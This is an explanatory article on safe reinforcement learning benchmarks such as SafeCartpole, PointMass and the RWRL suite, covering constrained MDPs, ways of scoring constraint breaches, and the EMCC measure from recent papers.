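# Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks: SafeCartpole, PointMass and the real-world challenges they expose

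## What these benchmarks are and where they came from

A safe reinforcement learning benchmark is a simulated control task with a safety limit. A program learns a task such as swinging a pole upright by trial and error, and researchers count how often it breaks a stated rule along the way, such as keeping the cart near the middle of its rail. They use these benchmarks to compare learning methods before trying one on a machine that could break. They include the limit because a program that scores well on the task alone may still behave unacceptably in use.

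SafeCartpole and PointMass are two small benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. In SafeCartpole, a motor drives a cart along a rail with a pole hanging from it, and the cart should stay between positions −2 and 2. In PointMass, a program moves a dot around a square and has to explore it while staying close to the behaviour of an earlier program that always heads for the centre. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) uses both to test a method for exploring under constraints. The paper credits the tasks to the Real-World Reinforcement Learning (RWRL) suite, a set of simulated tasks that researchers at Google and DeepMind released in 2020 to reproduce some of the problems that real machines cause.

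### Reinforcement learning on a cart and pole

At each time step the learning program, or agent, receives a description of the system, picks an *action* and receives a number called the *reward*. For the cart and pole, the full description, or *state*, consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. (The agent in SafeCartpole receives five, because the sine and cosine of the angle replace the angle itself, which would otherwise jump from 360 degrees back to zero.) The action is a single number that sets how hard the motor pushes and in which direction. In the ordinary swing-up task, the reward lies between 0 and 1 and is high while the pole is upright and the cart is near the centre.

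A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and learning adjusts the network's weights. The simulation runs in episodes, which in SafeCartpole last 1,000 steps (ten seconds at 100 steps a second). The *return* is the total reward the policy collects in an episode. Each step earns at most 1 point, so the return cannot exceed 1,000. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) trained two strong learning algorithms on the swing-up task with no complications added, and both reached a return of about 860. Part of the missing 140 is unavoidable, since the pole starts out hanging and the policy earns little until the pole is up.

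Most algorithms do not maximise this plain sum. They shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number a little below 1, and look for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t and the expectation averages over whatever is random in the system and the policy. Both the 2020 and the 2026 experiments use γ = 0.99. At 100 steps a second, a reward one second away then counts for about 37 per cent of its face value, and a reward five seconds away for less than 1 per cent.

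This arrangement is usually called a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict the next state. This assumption is easy to satisfy in a simulator but easily broken elsewhere, for example when a sensor sticks and the agent no longer observes the true state.

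### Adding a limit

A plain MDP has no place for a rule that the cart must stay off the end of the rail. One can subtract points for a breach, but then a big enough reward makes the breach worth its price. The *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) keeps the two accounts apart. In the notation of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the agent must solve

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^k(\pi) \le V_k, \quad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

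Here Π is the set of available policies, R(π) is the return, and there are K limits. Each limit has its own *cost*, a number at every step that indicates whether, or by how much, the agent has broken that limit. $C^k(\pi)$ combines the k-th cost across steps, and can be the total until the task ends, a discounted sum, or an average per step. $V_k$ is the *budget*, the highest value allowed for $C^k(\pi)$. A policy that keeps within every budget is *feasible*.

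Suppose the cost is 1 for each step the cart is out of range and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 25 per episode. A CMDP normally limits the *expected* cost, so a policy is feasible if the cart is out of range for 25 steps in every episode, or if it stays in range for nine episodes out of ten and is out of range for 250 steps in the tenth. Limiting the cost of the worst episode requires a stricter constraint. One way is to set the budget to zero, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if breaches practically never happen.

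The formula also requires someone to have written the limits down. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that operators of real systems often take their safety limits for granted and never specify them, and that logs of normal operation contain very few breaches to learn from. The size of the budget can be just as unclear, and for that case they mention *budgeted* MDPs, in which the agent learns a policy for each possible budget. The user then looks at how much return is lost at each level of strictness.

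### Measuring where a policy goes

SafeCartpole and PointMass, as Wolf and colleagues use them, leave out the task reward. The agent earns nothing for balancing the pole. Its aim is to explore, which calls for a way of saying where a policy spends its time. The *occupancy measure* does this:

$$\lambda^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{P}(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

The occupancy of a state s and an action a is the sum, from step 0 onward, of the probabilities that the policy is in s and takes a, with later steps discounted. The factor (1 − γ) makes the occupancies of all state-action pairs sum to 1. A cart that stands still at the centre with its motor off has all its occupancy on one state-action pair.

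Expected discounted cost is then the average cost over states and actions, weighted by their share of occupancy. Discounting gives early steps more weight. With γ = 0.99, the first second of a SafeCartpole episode carries about 63 per cent of the weight and everything after the fifth second carries less than 1 per cent, so a cart that leaves its range only near the end of the episode adds very little to the expected discounted cost.

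*Entropy* measures how evenly the policy spreads its occupancy:

$$\mathcal{H}(\lambda) = -\sum_{s,a} \lambda(s,a)\log\lambda(s,a).$$

*Maximum-entropy exploration* means training a policy to maximise the entropy of its visits to state-action pairs. With four pairs, a policy that divides its time equally among them has entropy log 4, about 1.39. One that spends 97 per cent of its time on the first pair and 1 per cent on each of the others has about 0.17, and one that never leaves the first has zero. This objective is awkward for ordinary methods because a reward function assigns each state a fixed value, whereas the value of another visit for entropy depends on how rare such visits already are, and so changes with the policy.

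The last quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one distribution p departs from another, q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

If a reference policy spends 90 per cent of its time near the centre of the square and 10 per cent near the edge, and a new policy splits its time equally between them, the divergence of the new policy from the reference is about 0.51. It would be zero if the two matched. The divergence depends on the order of comparison, and that of the reference from the new policy is about 0.37. If the new policy visits a place where the reference never goes, its divergence from the reference is infinite, so limiting this divergence severely restricts exploration.

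Wolf and colleagues combine these pieces into one problem, maximising $\mathcal{H}(\lambda^\pi)$ subject to $\mathcal{R}(\lambda^\pi) \le 0$, where $\mathcal{R}$ can be any smooth convex function of the occupancy measure. For SafeCartpole, $\mathcal{R}$ is the expected discounted cost of leaving the permitted range, minus a budget, as in a standard CMDP. For PointMass, it is the KL divergence from the reference policy's occupancy, minus a budget. This constraint falls outside the standard CMDP because no fixed cost per step adds up to a KL divergence. It also limits imitation more than danger, since staying close to a reference policy is safe only if that policy is safe.

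### The nine challenges and the RWRL suite

By 2019 reinforcement learning had produced programs that played Go and video games at superhuman level, yet few products or machines ran on it. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, put this down largely to the simulators on which researchers worked. In a research simulator data are practically unlimited, a bad action has no consequences, and the system follows clean and often deterministic rules. A cooling plant or a robot arm is slow or expensive to run, behaves partly at random, changes as it wears, and can damage itself. Often nobody has a good simulator of it, so the agent has to learn on the thing itself. The three authors sorted the difficulties into nine challenges:

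1. Learning from fixed logs that some other controller produced, with no chance to experiment.
2. Learning on the real system from few samples. In some applications a single time step lasts an hour, in others months.
3. Coping with very many state variables and possible actions, as in a data centre full of sensors or a recommender with a huge catalogue.
4. Respecting safety limits that the system should never, or at least rarely, break.
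5. Acting on partial information. No sensor reports the wear on a joint or the build-up in a pipe, so the machine seems to drift or to act at random.
6. Working with rewards that nobody has fully specified, that mix several aims, or that should take account of risk.
7. Giving operators policies and actions that they can understand.
8. Choosing each action in time, at the speed at which the system runs.
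9. Handling long or unknown delays in sensors, motors or rewards. A recommender may wait weeks to find out whether a suggestion was any good.

They also objected that researchers tend to report the average return per episode, even though they train on the discounted return. An average can hide the worst-served user or the object that the robot always drops. For many applications, they wrote, respecting safety can matter much more than a higher return.

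The authors based the list on their own and their collaborators' experience of applying reinforcement learning to working systems, not on a survey of failed deployments. Their claim that a method able to meet all nine challenges would suit many real problems is therefore an informed guess. A merit of the list is that most of it can be turned into code, which a larger team did next.

The 2020 paper formally defined the challenges and came with an open-source package, realworldrl-suite. The package builds on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that run in the MuJoCo physics engine, and adds a layer of code between the agent and the simulator. That layer can delay an action by 20 steps, freeze a sensor, lengthen the pole between episodes or report whether the agent has kept within a set of limits. Each complication can be adjusted from harmless to impossible. Mankowitz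 and Dulac-Arnold (2020) announced the package that August in *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges*. They explained that it covers eight of the nine challenges, leaving out explainability because it is abstract and hard to define.

An earlier benchmark, Safety Gym (2019), also set limits by having robots avoid areas of a flat plane. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues presented their own limits, on quantities such as joint angles and contact forces, as richer and more varied. A revised version of their paper appeared online in the journal *Machine Learning* on 22 April 2021 under a new title, *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. Wolf and colleagues cite this version.

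The suite is a simulator, so it can reproduce only the difficulties its designers thought to include. Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold acknowledge that further problems will appear on the way from simulation to a real application. The suite's ready-made "Easy", "Medium" and "Hard" benchmarks combine delays, noise, faults and changes to the body, but they do not include the safety limits. A good score on "Hard" would therefore be evidence of robustness but not of staying within those limits.

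### Where the names SafeCartpole and PointMass come from

Wolf and colleagues cite the RWRL paper as the source of both tasks and state that their environment settings follow the RWRL benchmark. This is reasonably accurate for SafeCartpole. The RWRL suite has the same cart and pole, and the limits it offers include the same kind of restriction on the cart's position. However, the suite calls its task cartpole "swingup" and rewards agents for raising the pole, while Wolf and colleagues reward only exploration. Entropies from the 2026 paper therefore can't be compared with returns from the 2020 paper.

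PointMass is harder to trace. The 2020 paper lists eight tasks:

| Body | Tasks in the RWRL suite |
|---|---|
| Cart and pole | swing up, balance |
| Walker (two legs) | walk, run |
| Quadruped | walk, run |
| Humanoid | stand, walk |

None of them is a point mass. The introductory page of Google Research's code repository lists a fifth body, a manipulator arm marked as less tested, but no point mass either.

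The DeepMind Control Suite has a point-mass task. The documentation of EnvPool, a software library that runs many simulated environments in parallel, includes an easy and a hard version and links both to the Control Suite's source code. Their episodes last 1,000 steps, as do those of Wolf and colleagues' PointMass, which run for 20 seconds with a step every 0.02 seconds. Wolf and colleagues most likely took the point mass from the Control Suite, directly or through another package, and credited it to the suite built on top of the Control Suite. They also seem to have altered it, because EnvPool gives the agent the dot's position and velocity, while they describe an agent that receives only the position.

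The mix-up doesn't harm their results, but it limits the comparisons a reader can make. The RWRL papers contain no scores or limits for a point mass. The KL limit, the reference policy and the budgets all come from the 2026 experiment, and there are no earlier results for PointMass in this form.

### Safe during training, or safe afterwards

A trained policy can stay within its limits even if the agent ran the cart out of range ten thousand times while learning. Those breaches are harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine they can cause damage. In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues sorted existing methods by whether they respect the limits during training or only once it ends. Some methods add a safety layer to the policy network, and an agent using this type of approach has learned a task without a single breach. Others break the limits during training but produce a final policy that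 respects them.

Whether a user needs safety throughout training or only at the end depends on where the agent learns. If it trains in a good simulator and only the finished policy runs on the machine, safety at the end may be enough. The 2019 paper is mostly about systems with no separate training environment, where exploratory actions have real effects. For the same reason, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues generally scored their agents in 2020 on the policy as it was learning, including exploration, while many researchers would remove the exploration for the test.

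A watchdog, a simple controller that takes over when the learned one is about to do damage, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The 2020 paper warns that an agent with no information about the limits may learn to rely on the watchdog.

The experiments of Wolf and colleagues concern the finished policy. Each SafeCartpole run took 3,000 rounds of training with 16,384 steps per round, or about 49 million steps. On a physical cart at 100 steps a second, that would be more than five and a half days of continuous motion, much of it under policies that had not yet learned where the limit was. Their theoretical guarantee, for systems with finitely many states and actions, applies to the *last iterate*, the policy with which training ends. Its entropy is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best achievable, and its expected breach, counting only the excess over the budget, is at most ε.

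That is still more than the closest earlier method offered. Ying and colleagues had proved in 2025 that the constraint holds on *average over training*. Suppose one policy exceeds its budget by 10, the next stays 10 below, and training keeps alternating between them. The average excess is zero, but a user who stops at an arbitrary moment has an even chance of getting the policy that breaks the limit. Averaging the policies doesn't solve this, because averaging two neural networks' weights generally doesn't produce a network that behaves like either. A guarantee for the last iterate does, though it doesn't prevent earlier policies from breaking the limit during training.

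## How a limit is written into a task and how breaches are scored

The designer of a benchmark turns a physical limit into a score in three stages. They write a test that the machine passes or fails at each time step, assign a cost to failure, and combine the costs from an episode or a whole training run into one number. Designers can make different choices at each stage, so two benchmarks that both limit the cart's position can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

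### The limits in the RWRL suite

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues provide three tests for the cart and pole. The cart's position is x, and the pole's angle from upright is θ. One dot over a symbol means speed, and two dots mean acceleration.

- `slider_pos`: $x_l < x < x_r$. The cart must stay between a left and a right bound.
- `slider_accel`: $\ddot{x} < A_{\max}$. The cart must not accelerate too hard.
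- `balance_velocity`: $|\theta| > \theta_L \;\lor\; \dot{\theta} < \dot{\theta}_V$. Either the pole is more than $\theta_L$ away from upright, or it is turning more slowly than $\dot{\theta}_V$.

The "or" in the last test matters because the pole has to swing fast to get up at all. It means the pole can move fast at the bottom and only has to be slow when it reaches the top. The printed formulas for acceleration and pole speed have no absolute-value signs, so taken literally they would put no limit on the cart's acceleration in one direction. This can hardly be intended, so the formulas are worth checking against the code before reuse.

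The walking bodies have longer lists:

| Body | Joints | Posture | Contact forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | each angle within its range; fastest joint below a set speed | torso upright; no dangerous fall, judged from the torso's direction | none |
| Quadruped | the same two tests | upright | feet below a maximum |
| Humanoid | the same two tests | upright | feet, head and torso each below a maximum |

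The joint-speed test depends only on the fastest joint, so a humanoid that moves one joint too fast fails it just as one that moves them all too fast does. The definition of a "dangerous fall" varies by body. For the walker it depends on the torso's orientation, and for the humanoid on how hard the head or torso hits something, so a humanoid that lies down gently would pass.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues chose all these limits to keep the machine from damaging itself, and they let users add their own tests. For each test, the software returns true if the machine is within the limit and false if it is not. By default, the agent receives these values along with its other observations. The values show whether the machine is breaking a limit now, but not how close it is to breaking one.

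The `safety_coeff` setting controls how strict the limits are. A value of 1 applies the basic limits, and lower values tighten them. According to the manual, 0 will probably make the task unsolvable. The 2020 experiments used 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. A later paper by some of the same researchers uses the same scale but describes 0 as "easy to violate" and 1 as "hard to violate". These labels are easy to misread because a limit that is easy to violate is a strict one.

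Later researchers have mostly used only a few of these constraints. *SPiDR* (2025), a paper on moving policies from simulators to real machines, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) both restrict cart position in the swing-up task, joint speed for the walker and joint position for the humanoid. Both call these the standard constraints. Neither paper uses the constraints on contact forces, which come closest to measuring damage.

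### From a failed test to a cost

The simplest cost is 1 when a test fails and 0 when it passes. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses this kind of cost for four simulated robots rewarded for moving fast. Each step above a speed threshold costs 1, and the budget is 25 per episode. The threshold applies to forward speed for the hopper and the two-legged walker, and to speed in any direction for the ant and the humanoid.

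A yes/no cost is easy to explain, but it treats a cart one millimetre out of range like a cart one metre out. The alternative is to measure the excess. For a range of ±2.0 this would be

$$c = \max(0,\ |x| - 2.0),$$

which is zero inside the range and grows with distance outside it. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses such costs throughout. Its cart-pole task limits the pole's angle and has the cost $\max(\theta/0.5\pi - 1,\ 0)$, so a pole at three quarters of π costs 0.5. The accompanying text describes the limit as a deviation of more than π from vertical. A pole at π hangs straight down and can't deviate any further, so no policy could break the limit as described, whereas the formula starts to charge at half that angle. The agent learns from the formula.

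Cart-pole tasks can set very different limits on the pole's angle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) requires $|\theta| \le 0.2$, which is about 11 degrees if the unit is radians, while the 2024 formula allows 90 degrees. A claim that a method "satisfies the safety constraint on cart-pole" therefore means little unless the reader knows the constraint.

The severity of a collision is sometimes better measured by energy than by distance. *SPiDR* also has a simulated race car that should avoid obstacles, and bases the cost of a collision on the car's kinetic energy. A crash at twice the speed involves four times the energy, so ramming an obstacle has a far higher cost than brushing against it. *Saute RL* (2022) uses a pendulum task where the cost is zero outside a marked zone and, inside it, depends on the pendulum's distance to an unsafe angle.

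The designer also has to decide whether a breach ends the episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* lets the episode continue, on the grounds that stopping it makes it hard to separate how well a method handles a safety signal from how well it maximizes reward. An agent loses its remaining reward when the episode stops, so it may learn to avoid breaches from the reward alone. Stopping also distorts the cost, since a robot that falls over after 50 steps can't break a speed limit in the other 950.

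### Seven forms of constraint

Once each step has a cost, the designer must specify how costs are limited over an episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven common ways to do this. The table writes them in one notation, where $c_t$ is the cost at step t, V is the budget for the whole episode, v or $v_t$ is the limit at a single step, and p is a permitted probability.

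| Form | Condition on the policy |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\big] \le V$ |
| Expected time in unsafe states | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t \text{ unsafe})\big] \le V$ |
| Chance of ever being unsafe | $\mathbb{P}[\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}] \le p$ |
| Expected cost at every step | $\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le v_t$ for all t |
| Total cost, almost surely | $\mathbb{P}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le V\big] = 1$ |
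| Cost at every step, almost surely | $\mathbb{P}[c_t \le v] = 1$ for all t |
| The same with a changing allowance | $\mathbb{P}[c_t \le v_t] = 1$ for all t |

"Almost surely" means with probability 1. The changing allowance suits cases such as a car that passes from one speed limit to another.

The most common form of limit is on expected total cost, as in the standard CMDP, which accounts for 22 of the 46 entries in the survey's table of methods. Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to its similarity to the return. An algorithm that can estimate expected total reward can estimate expected total cost in the same way and combine the two in a weighted sum.

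Some of the forms are special cases of others. Expected time in unsafe states is expected total cost when the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. Similarly, a fixed allowance is the case where an allowance that can change over time is held constant.

A less obvious result connects totals with single steps. Suppose the agent keeps track of its remaining budget η, which starts at V and then follows

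$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

The discounted total stays within V exactly when the cost at each step is no more than the remaining budget, $c_t \le \eta_t$. With no discounting, costs of 0 or 1 and a budget of 3, the agent may break the limit three times, after which its remaining budget is zero and it may not break the limit again. With γ = 0.99, the remaining budget grows by about 1 per cent per step, because later breaches count for less. The limit on the total thus becomes a limit at every step, which an agent can obey if it can observe η. Wachi and colleagues draw this result partly from the work behind *Saute RL*, which enlarges the state to obtain almost-sure safety.

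A similar proof shows that one can rewrite a limit on expected total cost as a limit on expected cost at every step, but the allowances in that proof depend on the policy's own past costs. In a two-step episode with a budget of 1, one policy may use the whole budget on the first step and another may use it on the second. Any fixed pair of allowances that permits both policies also permits a third that incurs a cost of 1 on each step and exceeds the budget. So an engineer can't in general replace the limit on the total with per-step limits fixed in advance.

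For the chance of ever being unsafe, the survey offers a safe substitute instead of a translation. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathbb{1}(s_t \text{ unsafe})\Big].$$

An agent that keeps the expected number of unsafe steps below 0.05 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of any breach in an episode. The substitute can be much too strict. If a cart leaves its range in one episode out of a hundred and stays out for 50 steps, the chance of a breach is 0.01, well under 0.05, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, ten times the limit. The policy fails the substitute even though it meets the original requirement.

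A policy that meets a limit almost surely also meets it in expectation, since an average can't exceed a bound that holds with probability one. The reverse isn't true, because many good episodes can offset a few terrible ones in the average. Wachi and colleagues note that the almost-sure forms usually bring more safety and less reward, and say the choice depends on the application. They also mention limits outside their scheme, including a cap on the variance of the return, rules in formal logic or plain language, and a requirement that the agent can always get back to a safe starting state.

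With any per-step limit, a breach can become unavoidable before any cost is recorded. Suppose a cart is at 1.9, inside its range of ±2.0, and moving outward at 2 units per second. If its motor can slow it by at most 10 units per second squared, it needs 0.2 units to stop and will reach 2.1 whatever the agent does, but the cost at 1.9 is still zero. In the benchmarks used in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a state counts as unsafe only if it breaks the constraint, so the agent has to learn which actions make a breach unavoidable. One of these benchmarks is a cart-pole task whose goal is right at the physical limit. The paper scores learners by their total failures during training and reports at least a hundred times fewer for its method than for established ones.

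### One pair of policies under several scores

A made-up example shows how much the scoring rule matters. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cart should stay within ±2.0. Policy A drifts to 2.1 and stays there for 50 steps in a row. Policy B is at 3.0 on five separate steps. (A real cart could not jump that far and back in a hundredth of a second, but the arithmetic is easier this way.)

| Score | Policy A | Policy B |
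|---|---|---|
| Steps outside the range | 50 | 5 |
| Summed excess | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Largest excess | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Summed squared excess | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Longest run of steps outside | 50 | 1 |

Counting the steps over the limit makes policy A ten times worse than policy B. Summing the excess over those steps makes them equal, and squaring the excess at each step before summing makes B ten times worse. With a budget of 25 steps over the limit per episode, A breaks the constraint and B satisfies it, even though only B would wreck the machine if the rail ended at 2.5.

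Each of these scores can be suitable, depending on what the limit protects. Time outside the range is a sensible measure if the limit protects a bearing from overheating, and the largest excess is sensible if there is a wall beyond the limit. If a benchmark fixes the scoring rule without saying what the limit protects, readers can't judge whether the score is suitable.

It is a mistake to average the signed value $|x| - 2.0$ and require the result to be at most zero, because the value is negative inside the range and safe steps therefore cancel breaches. If the cart is at the centre whenever it is not outside, each step inside contributes −2.0. A then averages −1.895 and B −1.985, so both appear to be well within the limit. A cart could even spend 952 of the 1,000 steps at 2.1 and still pass if it spent the other 48 at the centre. Replacing negative values with zero before averaging removes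 the problem. Rewriting totals into per-step limits also relies on costs that are never negative, since otherwise an agent could exceed its budget and later bring the total back under it.

Discounting also distorts the score. With γ = 0.99, a breach at step 500 counts about 1/150 as much as one at step 0. If A's 50 steps outside the range come at the start of the episode, their discounted sum is 39.5, but if they begin at step 500, it is 0.26. If B leaves the range at steps 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, its discounted sum is 4.1, so B with five early breaches looks about 16 times worse than A with fifty late ones. The undiscounted average is a better match for a machine that has to run all day.

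For SafeCartpole, Wolf and colleagues add a step by first fitting a probability density to the states and actions that the policy visits, as an estimate of its occupancy measure. They then compute the cost by multiplying this density by the cost at each visited state and action. The result depends on where the cart went and also on how well the density fits, which would not affect a plain count of steps outside the range.

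### Thresholds, overshoot and penalised return

The RWRL suite's true-or-false tests don't include a budget, so the researchers who use them have to add one. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, did so in a way that others have followed. They take the average cost per step over an episode, $J_C$, and compare it with a threshold β. From this they compute two scores:

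$$\text{overshoot} = \max(0,\ J_C - \beta), \qquad R_{\text{penalised}} = R - 1000 \times \text{overshoot}.$$

In a 1,000-step episode, each breach beyond the budget subtracts one point, the reward for one perfect step. Suppose a policy earns 900 points and breaks the limit on 215 steps, with β = 0.115. Its overshoot is 0.1 and its penalised return is 800. A policy that earns 750 points and never breaks the limit scores 750. The penalised return ranks the first policy higher even though it exceeds its budget, so a reader who cares about feasibility has to check the overshoot separately.

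The thresholds also allow many breaches. For the pole's speed near balance, Mankowitz and colleagues set `safety_coeff` to 0.3 and β to 0.115, so the pole may exceed the speed limit on 115 steps out of 1,000. For the walker's joint speed, β is 0.1. For the quadruped's joint angles, it is 0.7, so a policy can break the limit on seven steps out of ten and still count as satisfying the constraint. The researchers chose the thresholds so that an agent could solve the task while satisfying the constraint. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, since a task that none of them can solve would not show which is better. But zero overshoot on the quadruped is very weak evidence that its joints would survive.

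The coefficient and the threshold do different jobs. *ReLOAD* (2023), which proposes a learning method for constrained problems, tests learners on the RWRL cart-pole with 12 combinations of the two. Lower values of either make the task harder. For one baseline learner the results were:

| `safety_coeff` | β | Task reward | Violation | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 851.7 | 499.1 | 352.6 |
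| 0.05 | 0.115 | 851.2 | 451.5 | 399.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 858.7 | 33.3 | 825.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.115 | 856.7 | 0.1 | 856.6 |

The figures in the violation column appear to be the overshoot multiplied by 1,000, which lets us calculate the share of steps on which the learner broke the limit. At a coefficient of 0.05 that share is about 57 per cent for either threshold. At 0.3 it is about 10 per cent. The coefficient changed how often the cart-pole broke the limit, while the threshold mostly changed how many breaches were left out of the score. The task reward hardly differed across the four rows, so nobody could use it alone to distinguish the learner that broke its limit on more than half of all steps from the one that almost exactly met its budget.

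Most of these scores also cover only one limit. Mankowitz and colleagues use one constraint per task, so a policy that learns to slow the pole near the top could run the cart into the end of the rail without lowering its score. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues instead count breaches of each limit separately throughout training. This matters most for a body like the humanoid, where a total of 100 breaches might mean 100 joint movements that were slightly too fast or 100 blows to the head. Separate counts also let the designer give each limit its own budget, as the CMDP allows. They still don't show how far the machine exceeded a limit or whether the breaches happened close together.

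### Measuring breaches in a row

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure for the last of these gaps. They argue that a long stay in an unsafe region does more harm than a few brief ones, and that the agent learns more from brief crossings because they show it where the boundary lies. Existing scores such as the *cost rate*, the total cost in training divided by the number of steps, don't distinguish long stays from brief ones.

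Their measure has the name *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). To compute it, one first chooses a part of training, usually a third. For each episode in that part, one finds the longest run of consecutive steps with a cost and divides it by the length of the episode. Learners collect episodes in batches, and each batch receives the highest value among its episodes:

$$\text{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}.$$

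D is the batch, τ is an episode in it, $d_\tau^{\max}$ is the longest run and $l_\tau$ is the episode's length. One then averages the values of only the worst batches, 10 per cent of them in the published results. An episode like policy A's has a value of 0.05, and one like policy B's has a value of 0.001. In a batch of ten episodes, a single episode like A's gives the whole batch a value of 0.05.

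To test the measure, Eckel and colleagues built a small task, Circle2D. The agent moves on a plane and gets more reward the closer it is to the centre of a circle, but each step inside the circle incurs a cost of 1. It starts on the right, and the best permitted spot is in a corridor that cuts into the circle from the left, so the agent has to go round the circle rather than take the tempting direct route through it. Episodes last at most 50 steps, and the cost budget is 5. On level 0, the first of four, the agent can't enter the circle and incurs a cost only for trying. From level 1 on it can enter, and levels 2 and 3 add notches that look attractive but are dead ends.

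They ran five learning algorithms with three random seeds each. On level 3, the hardest, the results were:

| Learner | EMCC by third of training | Cost rate | Final cost (budget 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 0.42, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.21 | 9.00 |
| CPO | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 | 0.11 | 8.28 |
| SAC-Lag | 0.59, 0.37, 0.47 | 0.19 | 6.29 |
| SAC-LB | 0.45, 0.57, 0.56 | 0.11 | 0 |
| WCSAC | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

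CPO and WCSAC have the same cost rate, but WCSAC's EMCC is two and a half times CPO's in the last third of training. In its worst episodes, WCSAC still stayed in the circle without a break for about half the time, compared with a fifth for CPO. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely and that the cost rate did not show this. EMCC fell during training for the *on-policy* learners (TRPO-Lag and CPO), which learn only from their current policy's behaviour. It showed no clear trend for the other three, which also reuse old data.

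The last column shows that the two learners with the lowest EMCC late in training ended with policies that broke the budget, while the two with the highest ended with policies that had almost no cost. EMCC describes the worst moments of training, which on this task did not indicate how safe the finished policy would be. TRPO-Lag went straight through the circle in every episode, spending nine of 50 steps inside it. That fraction, 0.18, is almost exactly its EMCC, so an agent that ignores the limit can score well if its forbidden route is short. Eckel and colleagues recognise this problem and advise reading EMCC together with the curve of total cost, which here stayed above the budget.

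Batch size and episode length also affect comparisons between learners. On Circle2D, the on-policy learners collected ten episodes per batch and the others collected one. Since a batch takes the value of its worst episode, larger batches tend to score worse. This makes CPO's advantage over WCSAC more convincing, but it could exaggerate the on-policy learners' scores where they do worse. The score is also divided by episode length, which helps when robots can end an episode by falling over. On a hopping robot with a speed limit, TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB early in training, partly because its episodes were shorter, but its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76. However, the division also means that a robot that speeds for eight steps in a row and falls on the tenth scores 0.8, while one that speeds for 300 steps in a row out of 1,000 scores only 0.3.

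EMCC can reverse the ranking that simpler measures give. On a task in which a simulated robot circles inside a boundary, SAC-Lag broke the limit on 33 per cent of all training steps and TRPO-Lag on 17 per cent. But SAC-Lag's breaches came in shorter stretches, so its EMCC in the last third of training was 0.21, against 0.58 for TRPO-Lag. Which algorithm was safer depends on what the limit protects.

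Eckel and colleagues also report the average cost of the worst half of the test episodes, a version of *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). On a task in which a robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards, CPO's final policies had an average cost of 42.6, and the worst half of the episodes averaged 85.2, more than three times the budget of 25. Since 85.2 is exactly twice the overall average, the other half must have had no cost. Neither EMCC nor the overall average, which is moderately over the budget, shows this split.

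## SafeCartpole: why a limit on cart position makes exploration hard

SafeCartpole starts with the pole hanging at rest below a cart near the middle of its rail. The hinge between cart and pole has no motor, so the agent can move the pole only by moving the cart. Every 0.01 seconds, for 10 seconds, it receives its five observations and chooses a push. If x is the cart's position, each step costs

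$$c = \max(|x| - 2.0,\ 0).$$

The cart and pole come from the DeepMind Control Suite, whose swing-up and balance tasks differ only in whether the pole starts pointing down or up (*dm_control*, 2020). mjlab's *Cartpole*, a tutorial for a robot-learning library, reproduces the suite's usual reward as a product of four factors, which are highest when the pole is upright, the cart is in the middle, the push is weak and the pole turns slowly. A cart far from the middle loses up to half of the step's reward, so in the ordinary task the reward discourages the agent from going near the ends of the rail.

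SafeCartpole replaces this reward with entropy. Entropy rises when the cart covers more of the rail, so the objective pushes the cart outwards and only the cost counteracts this.

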